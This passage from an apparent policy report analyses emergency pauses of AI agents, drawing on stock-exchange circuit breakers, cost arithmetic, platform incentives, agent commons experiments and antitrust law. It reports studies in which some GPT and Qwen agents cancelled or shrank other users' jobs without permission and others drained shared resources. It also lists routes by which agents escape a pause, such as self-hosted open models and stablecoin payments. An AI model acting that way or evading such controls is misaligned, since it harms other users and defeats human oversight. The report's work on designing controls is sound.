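The exchanges told the SEC that prices had been stable after reopenings since the 2017 changes, but acknowledged that no day like 24 August had tested those changes. March 2020 was a harder test. Single-stock pauses rose sharply that month, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The market-wide halts exposed a different weakness, and after the first two, Nasdaq adjusted its process for reopening shares to make it more orderly, Reuters' *Nasdaq adjusts stock reopening procedure after coronavirus volatility* reports. In April 2025, shares fell steeply after new US tariffs, but the S&P 500 fell less than the 7 percent that triggers a market-wide halt, so the market-wide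 reopening procedure wasn't tested again.

The new price bands for overnight trading use two reference prices, the official close and a trade from the early evening, because news often arrives after the close and can make the closing price outdated. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges accept that the bands may sometimes keep a price from reaching its proper level, but consider protection from mistaken trades worth that drawback.

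### The break-even rule

Whether a halt is worth its cost depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let p be the probability that a real cascade is under way, C the cost of a false halt, and L the loss that a justified halt avoids, after subtracting the halt's own costs. Halting is better on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a false halt costs $1 million and a justified one avoids $10 million in losses, an operator should halt whenever the chance of a real cascade is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent, even if the alarm is probably false.

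The detector in the earlier example, whose alarms are real only 1 percent of the time, doesn't meet this standard. A full halt would make sense only if the losses it avoided in a real emergency were at least 99 times the cost of a false halt. A milder response might still be worthwhile. Suppose that slowing all agents for 15 minutes costs $50,000 if the alarm is false and avoids $6 million in losses if it is real. The break-even probability is then about 0.8 percent, which is below the detector's 1 percent, so the operator should slow the agents at every alarm.

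Waiting for more evidence can improve the operator's estimate of p, but it also reduces the loss that a halt can prevent. If half the avoidable loss occurs during a ten-minute wait, L falls from $10 million to $5 million and the threshold for halting rises from 9 to 17 percent. The wait is useful only if it makes the estimate of p much more accurate.

The rule is harder to apply after the event, because it may never be clear whether a halt was false. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that after a pause, prices tended to return to the range allowed before it. They took this as a sign that many pauses followed temporary shortages of buyers or sellers. The price might have recovered without the pause, making it unnecessary, or the pause might have given the missing traders time to return. The data, which predate the reforms, can't be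 used to distinguish between these explanations.

For AI agents, both C and L are currently guesses. A provider or marketplace could estimate C from its own outages, which interrupt much of the same work as a pause of the same length. It would need to record how many tasks failed, how many later succeeded, and how much the principals paid to fix the resulting problems. An outage usually comes without warning, so it may cost more than a well-planned pause. L is harder to estimate without records of real cascades.

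### Pausing one part and leaving the rest running

On 24 August, the exchanges paused hundreds of securities while related ones kept trading. A partial pause of AI agents could cause similar confusion:

| What stops | What keeps running | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An identity service | Shops and agents | Some shops refuse every agent, while others let agents in unchecked |
| A payment system | Shopping and pricing agents | Agents reserve headphones they can't pay for, and other buyers find them out of stock |
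| One model provider | Agents on other providers' models | Pricing agents treat the missing orders as a fall in demand |

The last case could start the kind of cascade that a pause is supposed to stop. Suppose half of a seller's customers use agents that run on the paused provider's models, so orders drop from 100 an hour to 50. The seller's pricing agent, which runs on another provider's model, is set to cut the price by 5 percent whenever hourly orders fall by a fifth. It cuts the price, gets few new orders because the missing customers can't respond, and cuts again. Rival sellers' agents then match the lower price.

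The pause in this example prevents less harm and costs more. If it prevents only $3 million in harm because other agents keep running, and the confusion raises the cost of a false halt to $1.5 million, the break-even probability rises from 9 to 33 percent.

One remedy is to tell the agents that are still running what has stopped. The paused provider could publish a notice with the start time and the services affected, so that pricing agents could treat the missing orders as unknown instead of zero. The S&P 500 index had the same weakness on 24 August. When a share hadn't opened, the index used Friday's price without marking it as old. A notice helps only if the agents' software checks for it, but it takes very little effort to provide.

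Another approach is to pause everything that depends on the stopped part. Options on an ETF already stop trading when the ETF does. In a speech reported in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016), Mary Jo White, then the chair of the SEC, said that trading in a fund can be orderly only if the market for its holdings works smoothly. The asset manager BlackRock argued that exchanges should halt the whole market when its normal mechanisms fail, because the many separate pauses on 24 August hadn't helped. The critical comment letter objects that this would stop thousands of healthy securities to protect ETFs.

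Wilson and colleagues suggested studying an option between these two positions, a market-wide halt that would begin when enough individual securities had paused. Similarly, a marketplace for agents could stay open if its rules paused sales of one headphone model, but treat pauses on 200 unrelated products within a few minutes as one event and halt all sales. The marketplace would need to set the threshold carefully, because a faulty detector could also pause 200 products at once.

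### What a false halt costs the people who use agents

A pause can interrupt an agent halfway through a task. A travel-planning agent may have bought a non-refundable flight but not yet booked a hotel, and the hotel may be full by the time the pause ends. Such cases would be less common if the pause blocked only new tasks at first and gave agents a few minutes to finish or undo the ones they had started. That would also let a runaway agent continue, so the marketplace might allow only cancellations and payments for goods already reserved.

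A pause meant for headphone sellers could leave patients without medicine if it also stops a pharmacy's agent from reordering insulin. The operator can exempt essential services, but it has to choose them before an emergency, because during a pause almost every business would call its own work essential. It also has to keep the list up to date, which some networks failed to do with their exemptions from route flap damping. An exempt agent could still have a limit, such as twice its normal number of orders, in case it is the one malfunctioning.

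Then there is the backlog. Suppose a marketplace can process 100 orders a second and normally receives 80. During a 15-minute pause, 72,000 orders build up. When the marketplace reopens, new orders still arrive at 80 a second, which leaves room for only 20 old ones. In general:

time to clear the backlog = length of pause × normal load ÷ spare capacity

Here, that is 15 × 80 ÷ 20 = 60 minutes. At a normal load of 90 orders a second, the backlog from the same pause would take 135 minutes to clear. A pause can therefore disrupt a system for several times its official length, especially if the system is busy, which is also when an operator is most likely to order one.

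False halts also weaken the control because people stop using it. If false halts come every four days, as in the earlier example, there are about 91 a year. Suppose that after each one, 1 percent of the remaining operators switch off the software that obeys the pause. By the end of the year, only 40 percent would still have it on, and most agents would ignore a pause during a real cascade. An operator who counts only the immediate losses from each halt will miss this effect and set C too low.

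### Reopening in stages

How a halt ends can matter as much as whether it was justified. On 24 August, many securities reopened after five minutes with large numbers of orders still unmatched, and paused again almost immediately. One trader told the NYSE's consultants that the market needed halts based on the supply of buyers and sellers instead of elapsed time. As a compromise, the reformed auctions start on a schedule, but the exchange can extend them if the orders don't balance.

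A marketplace can't run an auction for messages and tool calls, but it can restore activity gradually:

1. Agents ask about the status of their unfinished tasks, so that they don't buy something twice.
2. The marketplace lets them read current prices and stock levels but not yet place orders. Agents with instructions from before the pause can drop the ones that no longer make sense.
3. A random 10 percent of principals may place orders for five minutes. If the warning signals stay normal, the share rises to 20 percent, then 40, 80 and 100.
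4. If a warning signal returns, the marketplace goes back one stage instead of stopping everything again.

This schedule restores full access 20 minutes after the first orders. The marketplace should choose principals instead of agents, or somebody with 50 agents would have 50 chances of getting in early. It should also limit how fast it accepts old orders, since even 10 percent of principals could send more than it can handle if they all tried at once. The second step may shorten the queue. If half of the 72,000 waiting orders are out of date and their agents withdraw them, the backlog clears in 30 minutes instead of 60.

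A quiet early stage gives only limited reassurance, because some cascades need many agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, when agents acted on varied schedules, a fake headline seldom caused a crash with 400 agents but nearly always did with 600. A marketplace that doubled access from 40 to 80 percent could go from safe to unsafe in one step. Later increases should therefore be smaller than early ones, for example from 40 percent to 50, 60 and then 70, even though some shoppers would wait longer.

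## Why would each platform restrain its agents too little?

A marketplace may lose orders to rivals if it reopens slowly after a pause, and it may also lose business if it sets a lasting limit on how often agents place orders or change prices. But if the limit stops a price war from spreading, sellers on other marketplaces also benefit. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will tend to supply too little of anything that mostly benefits others.

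### Five platforms, five refusals

Suppose five platforms of equal size are each deciding whether to slow their agents. Each platform that does so loses $3 million a year in business but makes the whole market more stable, which is worth $10 million a year, split equally among the five. A platform acting alone would gain $2 million and lose $3 million, so it declines. If all five acted, each would gain $10 million and lose $3 million, leaving it $7 million better off.

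| Other platforms that restrain their agents | Gain from joining them | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 4 |
| All four | 7 | 8 |

Staying out is always better by 1, so the likely result is that nobody acts and nobody gains anything.

Let B be the value of one platform's restraint to the whole market, C the cost to that platform, and s its share of the market. The platform will act alone if:

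s × B > C

The market as a whole gains whenever B is greater than C. With the figures above, a platform restrains its agents only if its share is more than 30 percent. One with 40 percent would gain 4 and lose 3, so it would restrain its agents even if no other platform did. A larger platform has more business to lose, but its restraint also calms more of the market. If B and C both double, the platform with 40 percent gains 8 and loses 6, and the threshold is still 30 percent.

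Two of the five equal platforms could reach the threshold together. If they make a binding agreement to act, each receives 4 and gives up 3. A third platform would still do better by staying out.

Some of the lost business probably goes to rivals, which means each platform loses less under a common limit, but the limit is harder to maintain. Suppose 2 of the 3 lost goes to platforms without a limit. If all five platforms have a limit, customers have no faster platform to switch to, so each platform loses only 1 and ends up 9 better off. But if one platform holds out, it gains 8 from the others' restraint and another 8 in diverted business.

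### When a platform has its own reasons

For many harms, a platform receives much more of the benefit of restraining its agents than its market share, which is all the model assumes it receives. An overloaded server hurts the company that owns it, which is why providers already have rate limits. A customer whose agent runs up a $50,000 bill may demand a refund or leave, so providers offer spending caps. A company whose branded agent misbehaves in public also risks its reputation if people can trace the agent to it.

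These motives are weak when the harm occurs elsewhere. A provider has little reason to count the 120 requests that one of its customers' agents sets off on other companies' servers. A gateway that diverts failed requests to a second provider helps its own customers but may cause problems for that provider. A marketplace might profit from the first rounds of a price war, since cheaper headphones bring more orders and fees.

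How internet operators handle forged traffic gives some evidence of how companies behave in this position. An attacker can send requests with a victim's address as the return address, so that servers flood the victim with replies. Operators can filter out these packets before they leave their networks. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) explains that the operator bears the cost of filtering while the rest of the internet gets the benefit. An earlier article on CircleID (2014) argued that this was not a tragedy of the commons, because filters were getting easier to install and malicious traffic uses bandwidth that operators pay for.

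Both accounts seem partly right. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation*, report that they got 352 blocks of addresses fixed, but that about ten times as many remained open, 21 percent of them for more than six months. Attackers need only a few unfiltered networks, so those that remain matter a great deal. Partial restraint might help more in a price war, because each seller that slows down weakens it a little.

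An externality can also lead companies to overuse a control, as happened with route flap damping. A platform could similarly protect itself by refusing outside agents whenever it was busy, leaving other shops to deal with the retries.

Platforms also compete in the same market month after month, which could make restraint easier to sustain. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory that cooperation can last if the participants care enough about the future. In the basic example, the five platforms could agree to restrain their agents for as long as everyone else did. A platform that broke the agreement would gain 8 instead of 7 for one month, then nothing. It would soon be worse off, but only if its rivals noticed. They can read a competitor's published rate limits, but they can't easily see which customers have exemptions or how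 strictly the company enforces its rules.

### Do agents exhaust what they share?

The case for restraint also assumes that agents left to themselves would damage something they share. Several experiments test this by observing how AI agents behave. They don't examine companies' decisions, so they can't show whether a marketplace would accept a lower limit than its rivals.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If it takes 60 each month, the stock falls to 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, which is too little for another 60-ton catch.

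The researchers tested 15 models on this and two similar problems. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53 percent of runs, and over half of the models never managed it. Adding a newcomer that cared only about its own profit reduced GPT-4o's success rate to 33 percent. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource 22 percent more. Adding one sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last four months longer on average.

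Agents did better in a later experiment, but its rules made restraint easier. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew money from a pool that also doubled each round, and each agent immediately received a quarter of the value of whatever the group left in it. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. Newer models can't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-4o was one of the five.

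Borah then let one agent move last and take as much as it liked. The survival rate fell by an average of 77 percent, and GPT-5's fell from 100 percent to zero. The dominant agent had more power than the others but no larger stake in preserving the pool, because each agent received the same quarter of what remained. A platform with 40 percent of a market has both more power and a larger stake, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that a dominant platform will restrain itself.

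Scarcity makes cooperation much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four agents a shared energy reserve and no way to communicate. Three families of models preserved the reserve when it could renew as fast as the agents needed energy. When demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate, all three drained it too far. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved it if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

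In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a GovSim fishery could write binding rules and vote on them. With plenty of fish, the share of runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the increase wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 percent. Platforms would most need restraint when demand exceeds capacity, which is when these agents were worst at it.

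### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a situation closer to that of consumers' agents. Several users share something limited, and either a single agent serves them all or each has their own. The researchers ran 77 scenarios with up to five models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages | What helped the separate agents |
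|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget for research jobs | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | An extra agent that directs the others and ranks jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled successfully | 71% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
| A group order or booking | Honours a special request about twice as often | About half as often | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

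Greed explains only part of this. In the token-budget test, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, even though it harmed the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

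A lower limit on each agent would not have fixed these problems. The group orders often went wrong because an agent checked out before reading a message it had already received. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of previously failed runs, compared with 46 percent when they reran them unchanged. At the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' success to 95 percent, above that of the single agent.

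Shared information can also make agents crowd together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between one service that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two. In all 24 runs of one version of the test, all nine chose the larger service after a shared record showed that it was working again. Each time, six jobs succeeded and the smaller service went unused. An announcement that a marketplace has reopened could have the same effect on shoppers' agents.

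These experiments are better evidence for common rules than for any particular limit. The researchers could appoint a lead agent or block a checkout because they controlled the whole environment, which nobody does on the open web.

### What could make platforms do more?

*Spoofer*, a flyer from the internet research group CAIDA, lists similar possible remedies for forged traffic: regulation, liability, insurance, public shaming and better default settings from equipment makers.

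If every platform had to meet a minimum level of restraint, customers couldn't escape it by switching, so a platform would gain nothing by refusing to restrain its agents. The SEC's market access rule made certain checks compulsory for stockbrokers. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) describes the concern that led to the rule, that not all brokers were effectively controlling the risks of giving customers direct access to exchanges. With a similar rule for agent platforms, the regulator would have to choose the limit. Experience with route flap damping suggests that it should measure real traffic first and review the limit regularly.

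Liability would make platforms pay for harm to others. In the basic example, a platform that refuses to restrain its agents deprives the other four of 8. If courts make it pay that amount with probability q, restraint is worthwhile when:

2 + 8q > 3

A probability above 12.5 percent is enough, but even that may be hard to reach, because a cascade passes through many companies and someone has to prove which one caused which harm. A small company might also go bankrupt before paying.

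An insurer could require limits as a condition of cover, and it may have a stronger motive for restraint than any of its customers. If it covers the stability losses of three of the five platforms, one platform's restraint saves it 6 in claims. Restraint costs that platform 3, so a premium discount of 4 would leave both better off. But the insurer might refuse to cover cascades at all, since they could hit all its customers at once.

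Industry agreements are quicker to arrange than laws, but they have to deal with companies that stay out. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation whose agents leave some of a shared resource for others will soon lose out to organisations whose agents don't. They want a shared framework to enforce quotas, ration use or charge for it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation water for generations. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* identifies eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet:

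| Ostrom's condition | On one marketplace | Across the open web |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Yes, if it verifies principals | No membership, and new identities are cheap |
| Rules that suit local conditions | It can set limits by product | One limit would have to fit very different sites |
| Users help to change the rules | Only if the owner lets them | No common forum |
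| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | It can log all orders, but answers to its owner | Each company sees its own traffic |
| Penalties that start small and increase | It can warn, slow, fine and then suspend | Each site can block an agent from its own pages |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | It can run its own process | Mostly the courts |
| Government respects the users' right to organise | Usually | Competition law may restrict deals between rivals |
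| Larger systems have several levels of organisation | It can set limits for agents, principals and the whole site | No joint body above the companies |

The communities Ostrom studied were often small, and their members expected to keep dealing with one another. A few large platform companies fit that description better than millions of agents do. An agreement between the companies could therefore be easier to maintain than one between their agents, especially if an outside auditor checked that each company enforced it.

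### Would common rules protect the largest firms?

The fixed costs of compliance fall hardest on small companies. If monitoring and paperwork cost $500,000 a year, a platform with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $1 million spends half. The largest platform may even welcome the rule. With a 40 percent share, it would restrain its agents anyway, so the rule burdens its rivals and gives it 40 percent of the benefit from their restraint.

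This is a better reason to keep the rules simple than to have none. A regulator could exempt platforms that handle little traffic, since they can do little damage. The exemption would have to end as a platform grew, because the only marketplace without limits would attract the agents that limits would restrict most. The regulator would also need to count the traffic of all platforms with the same owner together, so that a large company couldn't qualify by splitting itself into small ones. Free software that applied the standard limits would lower compliance costs for the platforms that weren't exempt.

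## Can separate providers pause together?

A joint pause gives platforms only minutes to respond, compared with months for a standing rule. It also achieves little if customers can carry on with a company that hasn't stopped. Stock markets have long had this problem because several exchanges trade the same shares.

### One exchange slows down

In May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange would briefly suspend automatic trading in a stock if its price moved too far too quickly, so that more buyers and sellers could come forward. Other exchanges didn't share this safeguard and kept trading the same stock.

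On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, this happened to three well-known companies. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the times, converted here to New York time:

| Share | NYSE slowed trading | Share hit its lowest price | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | 2:47:15 | $39.37 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | 2:47:54 | $0.01 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | 2:45:47 | $67.98 |

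CME argues that the shares kept falling because orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. The timing for Procter & Gamble and Accenture fits this explanation, but 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it. CME also had a reason to blame the stock exchanges, since the heavy selling had begun in its own futures market.

The NYSE's slowdown can't have started the crash. Index futures reached their lowest price at 2:45:28, 24 seconds before the NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble. CME's system paused futures trading for five seconds at that moment, and the price then began to recover. The final report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), attributes the crash to the large futures sale and to the many trading firms whose automated systems stopped buying. It attributes the one-cent trades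 to "stub quotes", placeholder bids that market makers posted far below the market price. At most, the NYSE's slowdown worsened a few minutes of trading in some shares by removing one more source of buyers.

### Why German traders waited

When one exchange pauses, traders don't always go elsewhere. Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, studied 2,337 pauses in the shares of Germany's 30 leading companies between 2011 and 2015. On Xetra, the main market, a sharp price move triggers an auction that replaces normal trading for two minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds. Three rival markets had no such rule and stayed open. Theory predicted that traders would switch to them and make prices there more volatile.

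| Average | 15 minutes before | During the pause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on Xetra, per minute | €630,000 | €220,000 | −64% |
| Trading on the three rivals, per minute | €320,000 | €40,000 | −86% |
| Price volatility on the rivals | 0.09% | 0.06% | −36% |
| Gap between best bid and best offer on the rivals | 0.10% | 0.41% | +309% |

Most traders waited for Xetra. According to the researchers, high-frequency firms, which do much of the trading on the smaller markets, withdrew because they rely on Xetra's price to set their own and on its buyers and sellers to offset their risks. The few who still traded elsewhere faced a gap between buying and selling prices about four times as wide as before.

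Earlier American studies, which Clapham and colleagues cite, found by contrast that prices elsewhere became more volatile when the NYSE delayed a share's opening or halted trading in it. In one study, trading elsewhere increased during delayed openings, at much higher cost. In another, it fell during halts. The German pauses were also very short, so traders lost little by waiting. The researchers left out 240 pauses that came too close to the next one to measure separately, so their results may not hold on the most turbulent days.

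AI shopping agents have less reason to wait than the German traders did. If one marketplace stops selling headphones, an agent can still use another shop's price of $180. Gateways that pass refused requests to a second provider make switching even easier. A pricing agent that copies the largest marketplace's prices is more like a high-frequency firm. It might stop by itself if its software waits when a price is missing.

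### How US exchanges came to halt together

By 2010, CME was already halting its index futures whenever the NYSE declared a market-wide halt, but exchanges had no common pause for single shares. In June 2010, the SEC approved one. If an S&P 500 share moved 10 percent within five minutes, the exchange that listed it would pause trading for five minutes, and the others had to follow. The limit up-limit down mechanism replaced this rule starting in 2013.

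Coordination was weaker outside normal trading hours. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports that in those hours in March 2020, the prices of index futures and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, differed by more than 2 percent at times. Trading across these products fell by almost 90 percent. Optiver is a trading firm that would prefer the futures to stay open, so it has an interest in the issue, but a 2 percent gap between the two prices is hard to explain if both markets are working normally.

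### What a joint pause of agents would need

The exchanges could build on a common data feed and a regulator's approval. Companies that serve AI agents would have to create most of the equivalent parts:

- **A shared signal.** Every participating company needs the same message at nearly the same time, in a form its software can act on.
- **Authenticated orders.** Anyone who could forge a pause could shut down a competitor. Each order needs a digital signature and a unique number, so that nobody can send an old one again. Requiring signatures from two of three keyholders would protect against a single stolen key.
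- **An agreed scope.** "Stop new headphone purchases" is clear to a shop, but a model provider counts tokens and a card network sees merchants and amounts. Each company has to decide in advance what the order means for its own service.
- **A time bound.** The order should give an exact end time. If it said only "15 minutes", a company that received it two minutes late would also reopen two minutes late. A pause should end automatically unless somebody signs an extension.
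- **A way to reach agents on openly released models.** Anyone can download such a model and run it without sending requests to a provider.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet because nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An order to pause therefore has to take effect at something else the agent needs, such as a rented computer, a shop or a payment service. In the closed market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, approved gateways control access to outside data and could stop an agent whatever model it used, but they couldn't stop one that shopped on the open web.

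### Following one order

Suppose an authorised body issues a signed order at 2:00:00 p.m. to stop new headphone purchases until 2:15:00. A shopper's agent has just decided to buy a pair.

1. The model provider can refuse the agent's next request. It can't easily tell a headphone purchase from a hotel search without reading the request, so it may have to stop all the agent's work or none of it. The model's last answer, an instruction to buy, may also have left already.
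2. The agent host runs what Reid and colleagues call the harness, the software that turns the model's answers into actions. It can hold back the purchase, but if it checks for pause orders only once a minute, it may be up to 60 seconds late.
3. The protocol gateway can block calls to the shop's purchasing tool. If the agent buys through the shop's ordinary web page, the purchase never passes through the gateway.
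4. The payment network can decline the charge, but it may also block other goods from the same shop. An agent that pays in stablecoins bypasses the card network.

A pause order spreads faster and more reliably when each company receives it directly from the source. Suppose the companies check for new messages every 10, 60, 30 and 5 seconds, in the sequence above. If each learns of the pause only from the one before, the order can take up to 105 seconds to reach the payment network. If all four receive it directly, they all have it within 60 seconds. If each of the four steps in the chain succeeds 99 percent of the time, the order gets all the way through only 96 percent of the time, and a failure can leave several companies uninformed, whereas a failed direct message affects only one.

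Several layers can catch purchases that one of them misses. Suppose participating providers cover 80 percent of agents' purchases and participating payment networks cover 70 percent. If the gaps are unrelated:

share that escapes both = 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent

But people who run their own models may be more likely to pay with stablecoins. If half of the purchases that escape the providers also escape the payment networks, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of purchases escape both. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say their layered safeguards are robust only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons.

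### Who could stop the most, and at what cost?

A few kinds of company handle traffic from many agents at once. They differ in which agents they can reach and in how much harmless activity they would interrupt:

| Point of control | What it covers | What it misses | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | All agents on their hosted models, wherever they shop | Agents on models that people run themselves | Customers who use the same models for unrelated work |
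| Cloud hosts | Agents on rented computers, including those on openly released models | Agents on phones and privately owned machines | Websites and business systems, if the host can't separate them from the agents |
| Card networks | Card purchases at a very large number of shops | Price changes, messages and stablecoin payments | People's own shopping, unless agents' payments have a distinct label |
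| Identity issuers | Agents at every site that requires the issuer's credentials | Sites that admit agents without credentials | All the agent's other tasks, including cancelling an order |

Cloud hosts can reach some agents that no provider serves, but they're a poor first choice if stopping an agent also stops a hospital's booking system. Card networks are better for handling a rush of purchases, particularly if each shopper's agent has its own card number, though they can't do anything about a price war.

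A broad pause can do a lot of damage even if it reaches every agent involved. Suppose a provider serves 1 million agents, and 5,000 of them are rushing to buy headphones. Pausing all of them stops 199 uninvolved agents for every one in the rush. If agent hosts labeled tasks by type and the provider blocked only shopping tasks, which 50,000 of the agents were doing, the ratio would fall to 9. Better labels might therefore help more than signing up another large company, at least at first.

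### What companies can already tell each other

Information can move slowly between AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal testing only days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems without help, but in a cascade that one company couldn't contain alone, a delay of days would make a 15-minute pause useless.

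Some channels for sharing information about incidents exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities "without undue delay", and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Such reports arrive much too late to stop an incident in progress, though they can help companies prevent later ones.

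Agent registries don't fill the gap. The ERC-8004 registries can help someone identify an agent, but a listing doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Revoking the agent's credentials can, at sites that require them. The speed depends on how the sites check. Many systems let a site verify a signed credential without contacting the issuer, so the site learns of a revocation only when it next downloads the issuer's list:

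longest delay = the shorter of the time until the next download and the time until the credential expires

If credentials last an hour and a site downloads the revocation list every ten minutes, a revoked agent could keep buying for up to ten minutes, which is most of a 15-minute pause. Credentials that expire after five minutes would limit the delay to five minutes, even at sites that never download the list. However, every agent would then need a new credential every five minutes, and all the agents would stop if the issuer's servers failed for longer than that.

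Revocation is also an awkward way to pause honest agents because they need new credentials afterwards. A suspension that ends at a set time would fit better.

### When rivals agree to stop serving customers

Even if the companies solved these problems, their lawyers might object. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they usually treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits.

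*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause could count as a limit on output. The paper discusses a pause in developing new models, which would last far longer than 15 minutes. A court would probably accept a short emergency halt more readily, but it would still be an agreement among competitors to withhold a service.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but no company can be sure the others will stop. Felstead considers separate contracts with the same auditor, who would trigger the pauses, more defensible than a formal agreement among the companies. Even with the auditor, one company's failure would restrict another's output. The features that make a pause dependable, such as firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, would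 also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. The case for leniency seems weaker for a headphone rush than for the dangers Felstead has in mind.

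A price war would be the most awkward case for a joint pause. If rival marketplaces agreed to block price cuts for 15 minutes, shoppers would miss the lower prices, and the agreement could look like ordinary price-fixing. Blocking increases as well might look less suspicious, but the companies would still be agreeing to restrict how prices move. It would be safer for each marketplace to set its own limits on price changes and for any joint pause to cover only overloaded services.

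*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use this remark as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk. These are only allegations, but they give other companies a reason to be careful about announcing that they'll pause if their rivals do.

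AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has questioned their sincerity. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a narrower bill that would protect legitimate work on AI security risks.

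Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Companies currently have little general guidance because the agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they issued in 2000. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center.

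Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. These would suit an emergency pause of agents quite well, since the companies could specify the trigger, scope and maximum length in advance. Some risk would remain. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about which cases to bring, and private customers could still sue. A law requiring the pause would offer much stronger protection, because companies that obey a binding legal order aren't conspiring.

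## Who may order a pause, and who pays if it is wrong?

There is no law yet on pausing AI agents, but US stock exchanges have worked under a law on trading halts for decades. The courts have had time to decide who pays when a halt goes wrong.

### The powers behind a trading halt

Under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an exchange must file its rules with the SEC, which can reject them. Arguments about when to stop trading therefore take place in advance. When the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, the exchanges don't need permission to halt trading because the SEC has already approved the rule.

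Section 12(k) lets the SEC itself suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days. The SEC can also stop all trading on an exchange for up to 90 calendar days, but only if the President doesn't disapprove.

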